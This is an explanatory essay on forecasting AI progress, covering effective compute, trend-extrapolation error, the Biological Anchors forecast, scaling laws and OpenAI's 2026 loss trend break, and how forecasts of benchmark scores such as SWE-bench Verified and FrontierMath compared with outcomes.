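Many AI forecasts start from computing power, because analysts can count chips and operations more easily than they can measure ability. Training a model takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations, which engineers call FLOP (floating-point operations). More operations generally produce a better model, and better algorithms get more out of each operation. Effective compute is the number of operations used in training multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. If a company trains with four times as many operations as last year, using methods that need a third as many operations for the same result, its effective compute has grown 12-fold.

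### The four factors of effective compute

The computation in a training run depends on how much the developer spends on hardware, how fast that hardware is for its price, and how long it runs. Algorithms make a fourth factor:

Effective compute = spending × computing speed per dollar × length of training run × algorithmic efficiency

Analysts estimate spending from company accounts and from the number of chips in a training cluster. They get computing speed per dollar from the specifications and prices of chips, and the length of a training run from what the developer discloses. If the developer publishes the size of the model and of its training data, analysts can estimate the total computation more simply. Training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the data, so a model with 400 billion parameters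 trained on 15 trillion tokens needs about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations.

Algorithmic efficiency is much harder to measure. Researchers fix a level of performance and ask how much less computation newer methods need to reach it, but the answer depends on the task and the size of the model.

Around the start of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that spending on the largest training runs was growing by a factor of 2.6 a year, computing speed per dollar by 1.35, and total training computation by 4.6. Multiplying the first two figures gives 3.5, which leaves a factor of 1.3 for longer runs and inconsistencies between the estimates. Epoch AI also estimated that algorithmic efficiency was growing by a factor of about 3 a year.

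### Orders, construction and power contracts

A company can't buy a large amount of computing power at short notice. It has to order chips from manufacturers with full order books, find a site, put up buildings and contract for electricity. Much of this becomes public a year or two before training starts, through planning applications, company accounts and suppliers' announcements. Forecasters can estimate how much capacity is coming by adding up these projects, without assuming that a trend will continue.

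A commenter in *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* used this method to argue that training computation would keep growing at its recent rate until 2026. By then, builders would have finished campuses that draw a gigawatt for a single AI company, such as OpenAI's in Abilene, Texas. Large projects often run late but are seldom built within a few months, so training computation is more likely to fall short of the forecast than to exceed it.

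Past forecasts partly support the method. The AI 2027 scenario's predictions about computing power were mostly on schedule, but they were checked over less than a year. Volunteers in the Metaculus tournament forecast further ahead and overestimated growth.

Construction plans also show a company's total computing capacity, which is a poor guide to the size of any one training run. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4.5 cost OpenAI about $400 million to train, when the company was spending about $7 billion a year on computing. A developer can therefore make its next run several times larger or smaller without building anything. GPT-5 came out after GPT-4.5 but probably took about half as much training computation, because OpenAI had found that it could improve models more cheaply in other ways. A forecaster could have correctly predicted the number of chips that year and still been wrong about the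 largest training run.

Few contracts extend beyond about two years, so longer forecasts depend on funding. If growth continued at its mid-2020s rate until 2030, each leading company would need data centres costing hundreds of billions of dollars. Whether investors would fund them depends on revenue and on what investors expect AI to do next, both of which are harder to predict than the progress of construction.

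### How errors grow in a trend forecast

The usual way to look further ahead is to extend the trend. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how accurate such forecasts should be and tested the answer on the price histories of 53 technologies, from transistors to Japanese beer. They treated an exponential trend as a random walk with drift:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

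Here yₜ is the logarithm of the price in year t, μ is the average yearly change (the drift), and nₜ is a random shock. Shocks in this model are permanent. If the price falls unusually fast one year, the next year starts from the lower level instead of returning to a fixed trend line. Shocks therefore accumulate, so forecasts further ahead are less certain, even if the forecaster knows μ exactly.

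In practice the forecaster has to estimate that rate from the last m yearly changes. The forecast for τ years ahead is the latest value plus τ times the average change. Its expected squared error, measured in units of K² (K is the size of a typical yearly shock), is

(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The τ inside the second bracket comes from future shocks. The τ²/m comes from misjudging the average rate, an error that repeats every year and so grows with the square of the horizon. A longer record makes it smaller. The fraction in front is a penalty for having to estimate K from the same few years. The two error terms are equal when τ = m, so if a forecast looks further ahead than its record looks back, most of its error will come from a wrong growth rate. Taking the square root gives the typical error:

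| Yearly changes in the record | 1 year ahead | 5 years ahead | 10 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.5 K | 4.5 K | 7.7 K |
| 10 | 1.2 K | 3.1 K | 5.1 K |
| 20 | 1.1 K | 2.6 K | 4.1 K |

For transistors, K was 0.24 and the price fell by about 40% a year. A five-year forecast based on 20 past changes would predict a 12-fold fall and typically miss by a factor of 1.9. With five past changes, it would typically miss by a factor of 2.9. Either forecast would be much better than assuming no change.

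To test the formula, Farmer and Lafond made forecasts from each past date in turn, using only the previous five changes. This gave them 6,391 forecasts at horizons of up to 20 years. The errors fitted the theory well once they allowed for positive correlation between one year's shock and the next, which makes errors larger. If that correlation is 0.4, for example, the typical error of a five-year forecast from five changes grows by a quarter. Some technologies had trend breaks, but these were not large or common enough to ruin the method.

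The test somewhat favoured trends. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that had not clearly improved over their whole record, including nuclear electricity, whose price rose. A forecaster at the time could not have known which ones to drop. However, Farmer and Lafond report that changing the set of technologies made little difference to the results.

Using more information doesn't necessarily make a forecast much more accurate. *Wright's law*, the main alternative to extending a trend over time, links the fall in a product's price to the total amount ever produced. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that Wright's law was only slightly more accurate than extending the trend, and that when one method was far off, the other was usually off by a similar amount.

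Technologies that improved faster also had larger shocks, and this finding matters most for AI. Across the 53 technologies, K was about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement on the logarithmic scale. DNA sequencing improved fastest, at a rate of 0.84, so its price fell by a factor of 2.3 a year. A threefold yearly gain from AI algorithms is a rate of 1.1, faster than any technology in the data. If the relationship still holds at that rate, K is about 0.86, and a five-year forecast from a seven-year record would typically miss by a factor of about 20.

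In 2018 OpenAI calculated that the computation used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, which is growth of about 11.5 times a year. Epoch AI later estimated the long-run rate at 4 to 5 times a year. Over five years, OpenAI's rate gives growth of about 200,000 times, while a rate of 4.5 gives about 1,800. A five-year forecast that extended OpenAI's trend would therefore have been more than 100 times too high. Part of the early growth came from moving training from a couple of graphics chips to large clusters, which developers could do only once. After that, most further growth required bigger budgets.

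### The Biological Anchors forecast

The most influential forecast based on effective compute made the opposite mistake. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, published a model known as Biological Anchors. She used comparisons with biology to estimate how much computation it would take to train an AI system that could transform the economy. The comparisons included the computation a human brain performs and the total performed by the brains of every animal in evolutionary history, about 10⁴⁵ operations. She then estimated how fast available effective compute was growing and calculated when it would reach those levels. Tom Davidson published a successor in 2023 that added the effect of AI systems speeding up AI research.

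The growth rate turned out to matter more than the comparisons with biology, which attracted most of the criticism. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, notes that the model had to cover about 12 orders of magnitude. With steady growth of 2.5 times a year, that takes 30 years, and with growth of 12 times a year it takes 11. Choosing an anchor that raises the requirement tenfold adds only two and a half years, even at the slower rate.

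According to the retrospective, Cotra and Davidson came close on spending and the price of computation, and so more or less foresaw the boom in data centres. They did not account for training runs getting longer. Their large error was in algorithmic progress, which they estimated at about 1.3 times a year. Epoch AI later measured it at about 3 times a year. Cotra had warned readers that she had researched this part of the model least.

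Cotra's main evidence was a 2020 study in which Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown found that by 2019 researchers could match a 2012 image-recognition system with 44 times less computation. The requirement had halved about every 16 months, which is a fall by a factor of 1.7 a year. Cotra lowered this rate for two reasons. Large groups of researchers had been working directly on that narrow task, whereas nobody could yet work directly on a system able to transform the economy. Such a system might also need separate advances in several areas. Her reasons were plausible, but she should have raised the rate. Astral Codex Ten explains that measured progress can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks. The image task was easy by 2012 standards and researchers had already found many of the savings, while work at the frontier still had plenty of room for improvement.

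Cotra's adjustment to the trend from Hernandez and Brown made the forecast worse. Over five years, progress of 3 times a year compounds to a gain of 243. Cotra's rate gives 3.7, which is 65 times too low, and the unadjusted trend gives 13, which is 18 times too low. On the logarithmic scale, the relative absolute error (the forecast's error divided by that of assuming no change) is 0.76 for Cotra and 0.53 for the trend, so both beat the assumption of no progress. The trend's error was about as large as the Farmer and Lafond formula suggests for so fast a trend and so short a record.

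The error in total effective compute was larger still. Astral Codex Ten relies on John Crox's 2025 update of Davidson's model but gives different totals. In Crox's update, effective compute grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year under Davidson's original settings and about 12 a year in Epoch AI's data. At those rates, the gap after five years is a factor of about 2,500, and five years of actual growth equals more than 13 years of growth in the model. Astral Codex Ten gives annual factors of 3.6 and 10.7, which would make the five-year gap about 230. The blog also uses 3.6 for the measured growth in physical computation, so it may have mixed up two figures.

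Crox's totals suggest that the physical side of the forecast was less successful than the blog's verdict implies. Algorithms account for a factor of 65 out of 2,500, which leaves a factor of nearly 40 for spending, hardware and the length of training runs. Small yearly errors can compound to that much. If the yearly growth factor for each of these three was 28% higher than forecast, each forecast would look reasonably close, but their product would be too low by a factor of 39 after five years.

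The blogger Nostalgebraist had argued that an elaborate model could depend on one or two rough guesses, such as one about algorithmic progress. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the evaluation group Apollo Research, thought Cotra's model was overconfident because it treated quantities such as algorithmic efficiency as single values rather than as ranges that could change over time. Cotra had given readers tools for trying other values, but her model assigned less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those that many forecasters now consider most likely.

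### How well the rate of algorithmic progress is known

The figure that replaced Cotra's is itself very uncertain. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues examined more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. They estimated that the computation needed for a given level of performance had halved about every 8 months, with a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months. That is equivalent to a 2.8-fold gain in efficiency each year, with an interval of 1.5 to 64. Cotra's 1.3 is just below that interval.

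The estimate covers only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out improvements from later training, such as teaching a model to reason step by step. Some gains also don't carry over from one scale to another. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, beats older designs in large models but not in very small ones, so tests on small models would have missed much of its value. Other techniques work on one family of models but not on others, which would make progress look faster than it is.

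A public contest provides a cleaner but narrower measure of algorithmic progress. Participants compete to train a small language model to a fixed level of performance as quickly as possible on eight standard chips. *Evidence on AI R&D progress from NanoGPT*, a summary of a note by METR, reports that training time fell 31-fold between May 2024 and March 2026, or about 6.5-fold a year. The hardware stayed the same, so the gain came from better methods. But the model has only 124 million parameters, a tiny fraction of a leading model's size, and the list of records omits the many ideas that failed.

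Computing power remains important even as algorithms improve. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there “Secret Sauce” in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 models released between 2022 and 2025 and found that higher training computation explained 80% to 90% of the differences in performance at the frontier. Some developers used computation more efficiently than others, but counting chips is still a better way to predict which company will have the strongest model than guessing who has the best secret methods. Predicting how good that model will be two years from now also requires an estimate of how fast the whole field's methods will improve.

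### The price of a fixed capability

Better hardware and algorithms also make existing abilities cheaper to use. According to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, the cost of reaching a given level of capability has been falling by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. Part of the fall comes from distillation, in which developers train a small model to imitate a larger one.

Extending this trend for two years gives a price between 1% and 4% of today's. It is therefore fairly safe to forecast that the price will fall, but the future price is uncertain by a factor of four. Even the wrong end of that range would be much closer than assuming no change. Epoch AI gives two reasons the decline may slow or be smaller than it looks. Models probably can't shrink indefinitely and still handle a wide range of tasks. Distilled models also do unusually well on benchmarks and tend to be more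 brittle elsewhere, so a cheap model with the same score isn't always an equal replacement.

The price of computation has fallen less reliably. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd suggested in 2026 that it might be rising, which would happen if better algorithms raised the value of each chip faster than manufacturers could increase supply. The price of a fixed capability can still fall in that case, because the model needs fewer operations. But a forecaster who assumes that a given budget buys more computation every year could be wrong while chips are scarce.

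### What scaling laws predict

During pretraining, a language model repeatedly predicts the next token. The standard measure of how well it does this is its *loss*. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains that the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over many tokens. If a model gave the right tokens probabilities of 50% and 25%, the two values are 0.69 and 1.39, and the loss is 1.04. A lower loss is better. Researchers also call the loss log-perplexity, because raising e to the power of the loss gives the perplexity, here 2.8. This means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens.

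A scaling law describes how loss falls as training computation grows. In a simple form,

L = E + A × C^(−α)

where L is the loss, C is the computation, and E is the part of the loss that no amount of computation removes, because text is partly unpredictable. Developers find E, A and α by training a series of small models, then use the formula to predict the loss of a much larger one. Suppose E is 1 and α is 0.15. A run with 10²¹ operations has a loss of 2, and one with 10²³ has a loss of 1.5. Every hundredfold increase roughly halves the part of the loss above 1, so a run with 10²⁵ operations should reach 1.25.

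This is among the most useful forecasts in AI, because a developer can make it before paying for the large run. According to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), developers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But a scaling law only predicts the loss for a given method and amount of computation, not when a company will do the training or what methods it will have by then. Forecasting loss by date requires all the uncertain growth rates described above.

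By the same formula, if computation keeps growing by a factor of 4.5 each year and α is 0.15, reducible loss falls by about 20% a year. Each year's drop is smaller than the last because less loss remains, so loss should gradually level off over time.

### The trend break of 2026

OpenAI's loss did the opposite. In November 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published loss figures, which AI companies normally keep secret, and argued that developers should adopt loss as a shared measure of progress. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted a line with one bend to the 13 released models in these data. On this fit, loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. A forecast made at the end of 2025 by extending the old trend would have missed most of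 the fall in 2026.

The period before the bend was unusual too. According to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little in loss, though they were released almost three years apart. OpenAI's models improved greatly in those years, but mostly because of what the company did after pretraining.

In *gw's Shortform*, the anonymous commenter gw (2026) thinks this explains much of the bend. In gw's account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problems and applied two years of accumulated research and spare computing capacity at once. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described a model from around March 2026 as the product of two years of research. If gw is right, the steep line is partly a one-time catch-up, and extending it would be a mistake.

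A rough calculation supports this view. Under a fixed scaling law, the rate at which loss falls is proportional to the logarithm of the yearly growth factor in effective compute, so for loss to fall 7.1 times as fast, a growth factor of g has to become about g^7.1. If the effective compute in OpenAI's pretraining had been growing by a factor of 12 a year before the bend, it would now have to grow by a factor of nearly 50 million a year, which is not credible. If it had been growing by a factor of only 1.5 a year, the new factor would be about 18, which is high but possible. The size of the bend therefore suggests that pretraining progress had been unusually slow before 2026. It doesn't rule out a contribution from AI systems that help with research, which METR considers the main cause of the recent speed-up at Anthropic.

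Some of the bend may also come from the way OpenAI measured loss. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, the company changed the software that divides text into tokens. Longer tokens are harder to guess, so if the new ones are longer and OpenAI did not correct for it, progress before 2026 would look slower than it was. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact, though the blog Don't Worry About the Vase doubts this. The test set was also small, as OpenAI acknowledges, and came entirely from the company's own code. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) built the *Paloma* benchmark from many kinds of text because loss on one kind need not predict loss on another. A developer that puts more code into its training data could lower its loss on code without improving as much elsewhere. Raschka would also like to see the losses plotted against training computation, which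 OpenAI did not publish. Such a plot would help separate the effect of larger runs from that of better methods.

Even an accurate forecast of loss would leave much of a model's ability unpredicted. GPT-4o and OpenAI's later model o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their scores on a general capability scale as 127 and 149. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning, a later training stage that rewards a model for successful answers. The reverse happened in 2026, when loss broke its trend but the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, did not. METR tentatively attributes this to differences in how much models gain from producing longer answers, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime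 critic of forecasts like Cotra's, responded to OpenAI's chart by saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

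## Benchmark scores

Benchmarks directly test whether a model can do things like repair a program or solve a hard mathematics problem, which its pretraining loss doesn't measure. Most give a single score between 0% and 100%, which makes them a natural subject for forecasting questions. Scores tend to rise along a fairly regular curve, but forecasters who extend it as a straight line will go wrong.

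### Why scores follow an S-shaped curve

The tasks in a benchmark differ in difficulty. A weak model solves only the few easiest ones. As models improve, scores rise quickly while models are learning to solve the many tasks of middling difficulty, then more slowly once only the hardest tasks are left. A benchmark is saturated when scores approach the maximum and no longer distinguish between systems.

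If ability grows steadily and the difficulty of the tasks has a roughly bell-shaped distribution, the score follows a logistic curve:

p(t) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(a + bt)))

Here p is the score as a fraction, t is time in years, a sets where the curve starts and b sets how fast it moves. Taking the log-odds turns the curve into a straight line:

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = a + bt

A forecaster can therefore extend a straight line on the log-odds scale and convert the result back into a percentage. If b is the line's slope per year and p is the score as a fraction, the score rises at a rate of b × p × (1 − p) a year. The rate is highest at 50% and about a fifth as high at 5% or 95%.

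The value of b depends on the benchmark as well as on the speed of AI progress. If all the tasks are about equally hard, models will go from failing nearly all of them to solving nearly all of them in a short time. The speed measured on one benchmark may therefore be a poor guide to the speed on another.

### From two early scores to a forecast

Suppose the best system scores 10% on a new benchmark and 20% a year later. The odds of solving a task have risen from 0.111 (10 ÷ 90) to 0.25 (20 ÷ 80), a factor of 2.25, or a step of 0.81 on the log-odds scale. If the odds rise by the same factor the next year, they will reach 0.5625, which corresponds to a score of 36% (0.5625 ÷ 1.5625). Adding another 10 percentage points would instead give 30%.

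| Years after the second score | Straight line in percentage points | Straight line in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 36% |
| 2 | 40% | 56% |
| 3 | 50% | 74% |
| 4 | 60% | 87% |
| 9 | 110% | 99.7% |

The two forecasts are close in the first year, but by the fourth year the straight-line forecast in percentage points is 27 points lower. It then keeps adding 10 points a year, no matter how close the score is to 100%.

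If the first two scores are already high, the straight line overestimates later scores from the start. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 tasks in which a model has to fix real problems in Python software. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the best score rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. Adding six points every six months would take the score past 100% within two years, while equal steps in log-odds would take it to 94.5% at the end of those two years.

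Experienced forecasters make this mistake too. Todd blamed some of his low forecasts on not fully appreciating that a rise from 2% to 4% is as large as one from 10% to 20%, and much larger than one from 10% to 12%. The first comparison is nearly right on the log-odds scale, where a rise from 2% to 4% equals one from 10% to 18.5%. Treating all doublings as equal works as a rule of thumb only for low scores, since a score of 60% can't double.

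Low scores also contain little information. On a benchmark with n tasks and a score of p, the standard error of the log-odds is roughly 1 ÷ √(n × p × (1 − p)). With 290 tasks, that is 0.12 at a score of 50% but 0.42 at 2%. If the score rises from 2% to 4%, the log-odds increase by 0.71 with a standard error of about 0.5, so the true rate of progress could be close to zero or more than twice the estimate. Early forecasts are therefore unreliable even when the logistic curve is the right one.

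### Six routes from date or computation to a score

Forecasters can reduce the noise by using information from other measures. In February 2025, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues compared six methods of forecasting the best score on a benchmark. Each method starts from either a model's release date or the logarithm of its training computation. Developers often train small models for longer than is efficient, to make them cheaper to run, so the researchers replaced each model's actual training computation with the smallest amount that would have achieved the same loss.

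Two of the methods fit a logistic curve directly from the starting measure (date or computation) to the benchmark score. They use only frontier models, meaning those that no model released earlier (or trained with less computation) had outscored. The other four first fit a straight line from the starting measure to an intermediate measure of general ability, again using only frontier models. They then fit a logistic curve from that intermediate measure to the benchmark score, using all models.

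Pimpale and colleagues tried two intermediate measures, Elo and PC-1. Elo is a rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers. PC-1 is the first principal component of a table of benchmark results, a single number that captures most of the differences between models. Using either measure can help because a forecaster may have ratings for many models but only a few frontier scores on the benchmark being forecast.

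To test the methods, the researchers divided 38 models with results on six benchmarks into four groups by release date. For each group after the oldest, they fitted each method to all the earlier groups and forecast the group's scores. The table gives the typical error (the root-mean-square error) for frontier models, in percentage points.

| Route to the benchmark score | Starting from training computation | Starting from release date |
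|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The best forecasts used the release date to predict PC-1, and then PC-1 to predict the benchmark score. At the frontier, the date is a better starting point than training computation because it reflects both larger training runs and better algorithms, while computation reflects only the larger runs. The date is a poor guide to an ordinary model's score. When Pimpale and colleagues predicted the scores of all models, including weak ones released late, their error was 14.6 points using the date and 6.8 using PC-1.

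The backtest is too small to rank the methods with confidence because each period contained few frontier models. Some test periods covered only two months, so the results provide almost no evidence about the accuracy of forecasts several years ahead. Pimpale and colleagues also compared the six methods only with one another. An error of 8 points is good if scores typically rose by 30 points between periods and poor if they rose by 5.

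### Checking the projections for January 2026

For their real forecasts, Pimpale and colleagues used release date to predict Elo, then Elo to predict the benchmark score. Using PC-1 instead of Elo had worked slightly better, but some leading models lacked the necessary benchmark results, and developers had mostly stopped disclosing training computation.

The researchers made separate forecasts for low and high elicitation. Elicitation means getting the best performance out of a model by giving it better tools, instructions and supporting software, or more computation for each answer. It made a large difference on SWE-bench Verified, where Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the tasks with the researchers' own simple software and 62.2% with the best publicly known set-up.

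The forecast for SWE-bench Verified in January 2026 was about 55% with low elicitation and 85% to 87% with high elicitation (the paper gives slightly different figures in different places). The best score at that time was 80.9%, so the high-elicitation forecast was 4 to 6 points too high. Measured from 71.7%, the score OpenAI announced for o3 in December 2024, its relative absolute error was between 0.45 and 0.66, which is somewhat better than assuming no change. The record score can't be used to check the low-elicitation forecast, which was about models running in the researchers' simple software.

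The formula's forecasts for the two other benchmarks in the paper were too low. For Cybench, a set of tasks from professional hacking competitions, it gave 66% with high elicitation, and the best score at the end of 2025 was 82%. RE-Bench tests open-ended problems in machine-learning research. A score of 0 means no improvement on the code supplied with the task, and 1 matches a human expert. The formula gave 0.73, and the outcome was 1.13. The paper's central estimate for reaching 1 was December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. A model passed that level before the end of 2025, near the early end of the interval.

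Pimpale and colleagues had warned of this kind of error. They fitted their curves mostly to models that had improved through pretraining, and said that reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which produce long chains of thought before answering, might improve faster.

### The AI Digest survey's five benchmarks

The AI Digest survey asked people to forecast scores at the end of 2025 on the same three benchmarks and two others. One of the benchmarks, OSWorld, tests simple tasks on a desktop computer, such as adding page numbers to a document. o3 was announced during the survey and raised the best known score on three of the five benchmarks, so the table gives the relative absolute error with starting values from before and after the announcement.

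| Benchmark | Start, before and after o3 | Median forecast | Outcome | Error ratio, earlier start | Error ratio, later start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60, 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55%, 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.27 | 0.77 |
| Cybench | 35%, 35% | 62% | 82% | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| OSWorld | 24.5%, 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| FrontierMath | 2%, 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.02 | 0.04 |

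The median beat the no-change baseline on every benchmark, whichever starting value was used. On RE-Bench, the median was 0.03 away from the outcome, compared with 0.40 for the formula. The formula was slightly closer than the median on Cybench and SWE-bench Verified.

The starting value matters most for SWE-bench Verified, where using the later one makes the ratio nearly three times as high. The forecast was 7 points off either way, but o3 had made most of the gain over the earlier starting value before the year began. Neither ratio is fair to every respondent, because AI Digest updated the reference scores several weeks after the survey opened, and Epoch AI found that some respondents had reasoned from the old figure of 55%. A forecast of 88% was bold for them but only moderately bold for someone who knew about o3.

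For FrontierMath, the choice of starting score barely changes the ratio for the combined median. That median was nearly perfect only because low forecasts from before o3 offset high ones from after it. The earlier respondents had seen a score of 2%, and measured from there, their ratio is about 0.8, not much better than assuming no change.

Other forecasters overreacted to o3 more than the survey's later respondents did. The crowd forecast on Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024) was 65.7% when 15 people had contributed, with half of the probability between 52% and 78.5%. Its ratio is 1.5, so assuming no change from the starting score of 24% would have been more accurate. Epoch AI's own analyst had thought 75% was a reasonable forecast, because about three-quarters of the problems were at undergraduate or graduate level and he expected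 models to solve most of those. The difficulty levels turned out to be a poor guide to which problems models could solve, partly because a model can sometimes guess an answer from an informal argument without a proof.

### Cybench and SWE-bench Verified

Respondents underestimated scores most on Cybench and overestimated them most clearly on SWE-bench Verified. Only a few dozen respondents explained their forecasts, so Epoch AI's account of these errors is partly guesswork. On Cybench, some respondents noted that the tasks were hard but did not extend the trend in past scores. Many also expected developers to withhold high scores, since a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny, but developers were less reluctant to publish than they expected. Respondents did recognize that they were uncertain, as 70% of their 80% intervals contained the outcome.

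On SWE-bench Verified, respondents argued that reasoning models suited programming and that developers were working specifically to raise this score. Some added that benchmarks saturate quickly once scores start rising steeply. Epoch AI considers these arguments broadly right and was puzzled that the score stopped near 80%.

From the scores known after o3, respondents' median forecasts implied similar gains in log-odds, 1.11 on Cybench and 1.06 on SWE-bench Verified. The actual gains were 2.14 and 0.51, so the gain on Cybench was about four times as large.

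Faulty tests may explain much of the slow progress on SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark checks a model's code repairs by running automated tests, which can reject a repair that works. OpenAI had at least six software engineers review each of the 138 problems that o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. The engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of these problems. In one case, the tests required a function name that the problem description didn't give. In another, the tests checked repairs to three faults when the description covered only one.

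That makes 82 flawed problems, or about 16% of the 500. If models could solve these only by luck, the highest achievable score was about 84%, and 80.9% was close to it. Epoch AI had doubted that flaws capped the score at 80%, because other analyses put the error rate at 5% to 10% and because, between them, models had solved 87% of the problems. OpenAI's audit suggests that a model could solve a supposedly impossible problem by learning the missing requirement during training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 of these problems, and in one case its reasoning mentioned details from the software's later release notes.

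For a benchmark with a ceiling of c, the right scale for a score p is ln(p ÷ (c − p)). On this scale, the gain on SWE-bench Verified in 2025 was about 1.5 if the ceiling is 84% and about 1.0 if it is 87%. Assuming a ceiling of 100% gives a gain of only 0.51. The forecasters predicted 1.06, which is between the first two figures, so they may have judged the speed of progress about right but overestimated the benchmark's ceiling.

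The same ceiling would have affected everyone who forecast this score. The AI 2027 scenario had it rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%, according to *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. That is a relative absolute error of 4.2, meaning the forecast missed by 4.2 times as much as one that assumed no change. The scenario, the survey's respondents and Pimpale and colleagues all overshot, but their errors are not independent evidence of excessive optimism because all three forecasts hit the same unexpected ceiling.

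RE-Bench has the opposite problem. Its maximum score is well above 1, but nobody knows exactly what it is. Pimpale and colleagues put it at 1.67 when they fitted their curve. Epoch AI averaged the estimated maximum for each task and got 1.82. Some survey respondents forecast scores above 1.82, apparently because they had not considered that there was a limit.

### Forecasts several years ahead

Forecasts over longer periods have mostly been too low. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected forecasts between June and October 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT (Forecasting Research Institute, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*). Three of its questions were about benchmarks for language models: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The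 Forecasting Research Institute later calculated the probability that participants had given to the scores that models achieved.

| Benchmark | Probability from specialists | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |

These figures are weaker evidence of poor forecasting than they look. If they are the chances of a score at least as high as the actual one, a calibrated forecaster would average about 50% over many questions, since half of all outcomes should fall above the median forecast. The specialists averaged 30% and the superforecasters 12%. If the questions were independent, a calibrated forecaster would assign probabilities as low as the superforecasters' to all three outcomes less than 1% of the time. But the same models drove all three scores, so a single surprise about language models could account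 for the whole table.

The LEAP panel also underestimated progress on much harder benchmarks. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median expert expected a FrontierMath score of 75% by 2030 and the median member of the public expected 50%. Only 23% of the experts expected 90% or more. Todd, who was more optimistic than most of the panel, forecast 32% for the end of 2026 and 97% for 2030. The best score was already above 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026.

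Part of that rise came from repairs to the benchmark. On 12 June 2026, Epoch AI released a second version after an audit found errors in 42% of the problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the new version corrected 123 of the 300 problems in the main set and removed 5. Every model scores higher on the new version, though the ranking is similar. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 87% on the day the new version came out. The panel had made its forecasts about the old version.

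If every flawed problem was unanswerable, the highest possible score on the old version was 172 out of 300, or 57%. A model that gets 94% on the new version would then have scored about 54% on the old one, almost exactly in line with the log-odds trend from 24% to 40.7% during 2025. Models could probably still have reached the expected answer on some of the flawed problems, so the true equivalent lies somewhere between 54% and 94%. Todd's 32% was too low even for the bottom of that range. The experts' 75% for 2030 is harder to judge, because it may have been higher than any model could score on the old version.

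Epoch AI had seen signs of a limit earlier without knowing the cause. When GPT-5 was one of the leading models, at least one model had solved 57% of the problems in the old version in at least one attempt. *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* estimated that those models would not reach 70% even with unlimited attempts. The share of problems with no known error was also 57%. This match may be a coincidence, but it illustrates how easily errors in a test can be mistaken for a limit on the models' ability.

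The panel's other benchmark was the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a collection of problems from programming contests. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the panel forecast the best score at the end of 2026 and at the end of 2030. The median expert forecast 14% and 33%, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, matching the median expert's forecast for 2030 about five years early. Todd, who had forecast 23% for the end of 2026, reports that the best score at the end of 2025 was 53%.

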